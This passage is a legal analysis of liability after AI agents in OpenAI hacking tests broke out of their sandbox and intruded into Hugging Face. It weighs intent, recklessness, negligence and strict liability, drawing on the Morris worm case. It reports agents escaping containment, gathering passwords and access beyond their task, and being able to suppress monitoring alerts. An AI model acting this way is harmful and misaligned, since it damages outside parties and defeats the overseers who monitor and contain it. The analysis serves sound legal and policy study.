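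Schneier asks how the intrusion differs from the Morris worm, which was "also an experiment that escaped the lab". In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across computers on the early internet. He wanted to show how weak security was without breaking anything. To avoid overloading machines, he had the worm check whether each computer was already running a copy. Because an administrator could fake a positive result, he also had the worm copy itself one time in seven even when the check was positive. That was far too often, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres slowed down or crashed.

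A jury convicted Morris under an earlier version of the hacking statute, which punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and thereby caused a loss. He argued that "intentionally" also applied to the loss, so the government had to prove he meant to cause it. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court disagreed, holding that the statute required intent only for the access, which he had clearly intended. He received three years' probation, community service and a fine of about $10,000.

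The case does help a prosecutor in two ways. First, Morris was convicted even though the damage was a side effect in every sense that matters to double effect. Second, he was convicted even though the worm spread without further instructions. A person who sends a program into other people's computers is responsible for the access, even if he doesn't choose each target.

But Morris released his worm on purpose, because the experiment was to get into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its agents contained. The cases would be closer if Morris had tested the worm on an isolated network and it had escaped through a flaw in the network's defenses. He might then have been very careless, but the court's reasoning probably would not have covered him, because it relied on intentional access, which would have been missing.

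Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a remote software update allegedly damaged customers' cars. The court let the claim proceed, but there too the company meant to access the computers, and only the damage was accidental.

### What the experts say

Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the current statute. The law professor Ryan Calo also thinks a criminal case is unlikely to succeed. He said in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that the company would have to be at least reckless, which he explained as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway.

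That describes knowledge, not recklessness. Calo's conclusion may still be right for the hacking statute, which requires intentional access, because substantial certainty is about the least a court could accept as intent. The same conclusion wouldn't follow for an offense that really required only recklessness.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, made the opposite case at a Senate hearing. He suggested that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the July events, the result would read like an indictment that included the defendant's confession. The substitution shows how serious the conduct was, but it also adds the element that a prosecutor can't prove, a person who knew that the access was unauthorized and intended it.

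The privacy lawyer Elimu Kajunju told Johnson that the first company whose agents did this could say it had no idea they could, but that after a second, third or fourth incident nobody can say so, and a repeat would be at least "knowing". He is right that surprise becomes a weaker defense as incidents accumulate. Calo likewise expects that proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard" from now on.

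A company that runs another test despite several such incidents may well be reckless, but calling its conduct "knowing" goes too far. The incidents show that agents can break out and attack strangers, not that any particular test is practically certain to end that way. When each company learned of the danger also matters more than the order of the incidents. Anthropic announced its intrusions after OpenAI did, but it found them in old transcripts, so it had no warning from OpenAI's case when they happened.

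The government seems to have set its own threshold even higher. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, told Congress that the bureau should go after people who create such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". That would limit investigations to people who acted with purpose, the highest grade of fault, and no developer in these cases acted with anything close to purpose.

### Strict liability and the agent's own agenda

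Since criminal charges look difficult, much of the debate is about who should pay. Jack Nelson, the security chief of the software company Ivanti, compares a developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner didn't want the tiger to hurt anyone but is responsible for not locking the cage. This is an argument about negligence, but under the law on wild animals, the owner of an escaped tiger is usually liable even if the cage had a good lock.

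Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, argues for applying that stricter rule to frontier AI. American courts already apply strict liability to blasting, crop dusting and keeping wild animals, because these remain dangerous however careful people are. Weil argues that the July intrusion is a similar case, because OpenAI's precautions were not obviously careless, a victim would struggle to prove what counts as reasonable care in training and containing such a model, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

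Weil wrote this within days of OpenAI's announcement, before the company published its account of the May sightings and the June alert. Those facts make a negligence case look considerably easier, so the incident is a weaker argument for strict liability than it first appeared. The general argument for strict liability doesn't depend on this incident. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm whether or not it measured the risk, so the prospect of paying compensation gives it no reason to avoid measuring. It can then choose whichever precaution is cheapest.

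Courts would have to stretch existing doctrine somewhat, however. The Restatement reserves the rule for uncommon activities that create a highly significant risk of *physical* harm despite reasonable care. Hugging Face lost control of data and passwords and had to pay for a clean-up, which is probably not physical harm in the Restatement's sense. A legislature could solve this. Weil describes bills in Rhode Island and New York that would make a developer liable, however careful it had been, when no user or intermediary was at fault and its system did something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it.

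Weil also considers a narrower change, in which courts would treat an AI system somewhat like an employee. Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. A nightclub is liable if its bouncer breaks someone's arm while throwing him out, but not if the bouncer leaves the door to attack a romantic rival. Under this approach, OpenAI would probably be liable for the intrusion, because the agents were pursuing a high score, which was the goal OpenAI had given them. A developer would probably not be liable if an agent pursued an unintended goal that it had picked up in training.

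This line roughly matches the one between specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. The result is odd, because the developer would be liable for an agent that cheats at its task but not for one whose training had gone so wrong that it abandoned the task. The bouncer analogy is weakest here, since a developer's training produces the learned goal, even if by accident, while a nightclub doesn't create its bouncer's jealousy.

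The July record also shows how hard it would be to decide whether an agent was still doing the job it was given. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. One noted that it had "diverged" from the original challenge. Lawyers could argue either side, but the damage to Hugging Face would be the same. Strict liability avoids the question, which is a good reason to prefer it to the employee analogy.

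### Writing a new offense

Legislators who want criminal liability have to decide which state of mind to require, and for what, in any federal bill on the subject, including the one associated with Senators Hawley and Murphy. A bill that kept the requirement of intentional access and only mentioned AI agents by name would change very little. A bill that required knowledge of the intrusion would reach a developer that watched one happen and did nothing, but it probably would not have reached OpenAI in July.

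To cover a developer that took an unjustified risk, the offense would have to concern running or releasing the system instead of accessing a computer. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya discusses a possible gap in Britain's 1990 hacking law and asks whether it should be a crime to recklessly or negligently release a system that can cause real cyber harm. Recklessness seems the better standard, because a crime of negligence would catch companies that misconfigured a sandbox without realising it, and the prospect of paying damages can deal with them.

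Using the word "release" would be a mistake, because OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage. European Union law may already have this problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty to report serious incidents begins when a company puts a model on the market, so it may not cover a model that exists only for research.

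### The grade of fault for a first incident and a repeat

Nothing in the public record suggests that OpenAI acted with purpose, and the record does not support a finding of knowledge either. Before July 8, staff had seen agents reach the internet and take over an internal system, but those incidents did not make a break-in at another company practically certain.

The case for negligence is strong. OpenAI was training a model to be unusually persistent and, with safeguards off, setting it hacking tasks, 198 of which no model had solved. It had already caught agents going outside their bounds. A reasonable developer would have asked whether the agents might attack an outsider, and would have monitored them much more closely once the tests resumed. It is less clear whether OpenAI's conduct was also a gross deviation, as criminal negligence requires, since it did stop and repair the system before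 resuming.

Recklessness is possible but unproven. It requires that someone was aware of a substantial risk to outsiders. The responders of July 5 were clearly aware of a danger to OpenAI's own systems, and the team that saw forbidden internet access in May had reason to worry about other people's systems. But the public record doesn't identify anyone who connected these two concerns and had the authority to stop the tests. An internal message from those two days in July that said "they could get out and attack someone" would be strong evidence of recklessness. The dates of the 80 or so losses of control might be too. If many came before July and managers had heard about them, it would be hard to believe that nobody had considered outsiders.

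If a developer skips an easy precaution and a similar intrusion follows, recklessness becomes the natural charge. Anyone who now runs a hacking test on a capable agent knows that such agents have attacked outside parties and that a sandbox may be badly configured. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also disclosed that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts, so a developer that relied on monitoring alone would be taking a known risk. A careful developer could still have an accident without being reckless. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that after the intrusion OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and announced stricter isolation and more monitoring. If those measures are as good as they sound and an agent gets out anyway, OpenAI would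 have a better defense than it has for what happened in July.

Even a repeat intrusion would not normally amount to knowledge. It could if a developer ran the same model on the same tasks in the same leaky sandbox, since last time the agents were online within about a day of the restart and inside Hugging Face three days later. Knowledge would more likely come from staff seeing an agent inside an outsider's computers and letting it finish the test. They would then know whose computers it was in and that it had no permission to be there. A prosecutor could argue, with real support from *Morris*, that the access was intentional from that moment.
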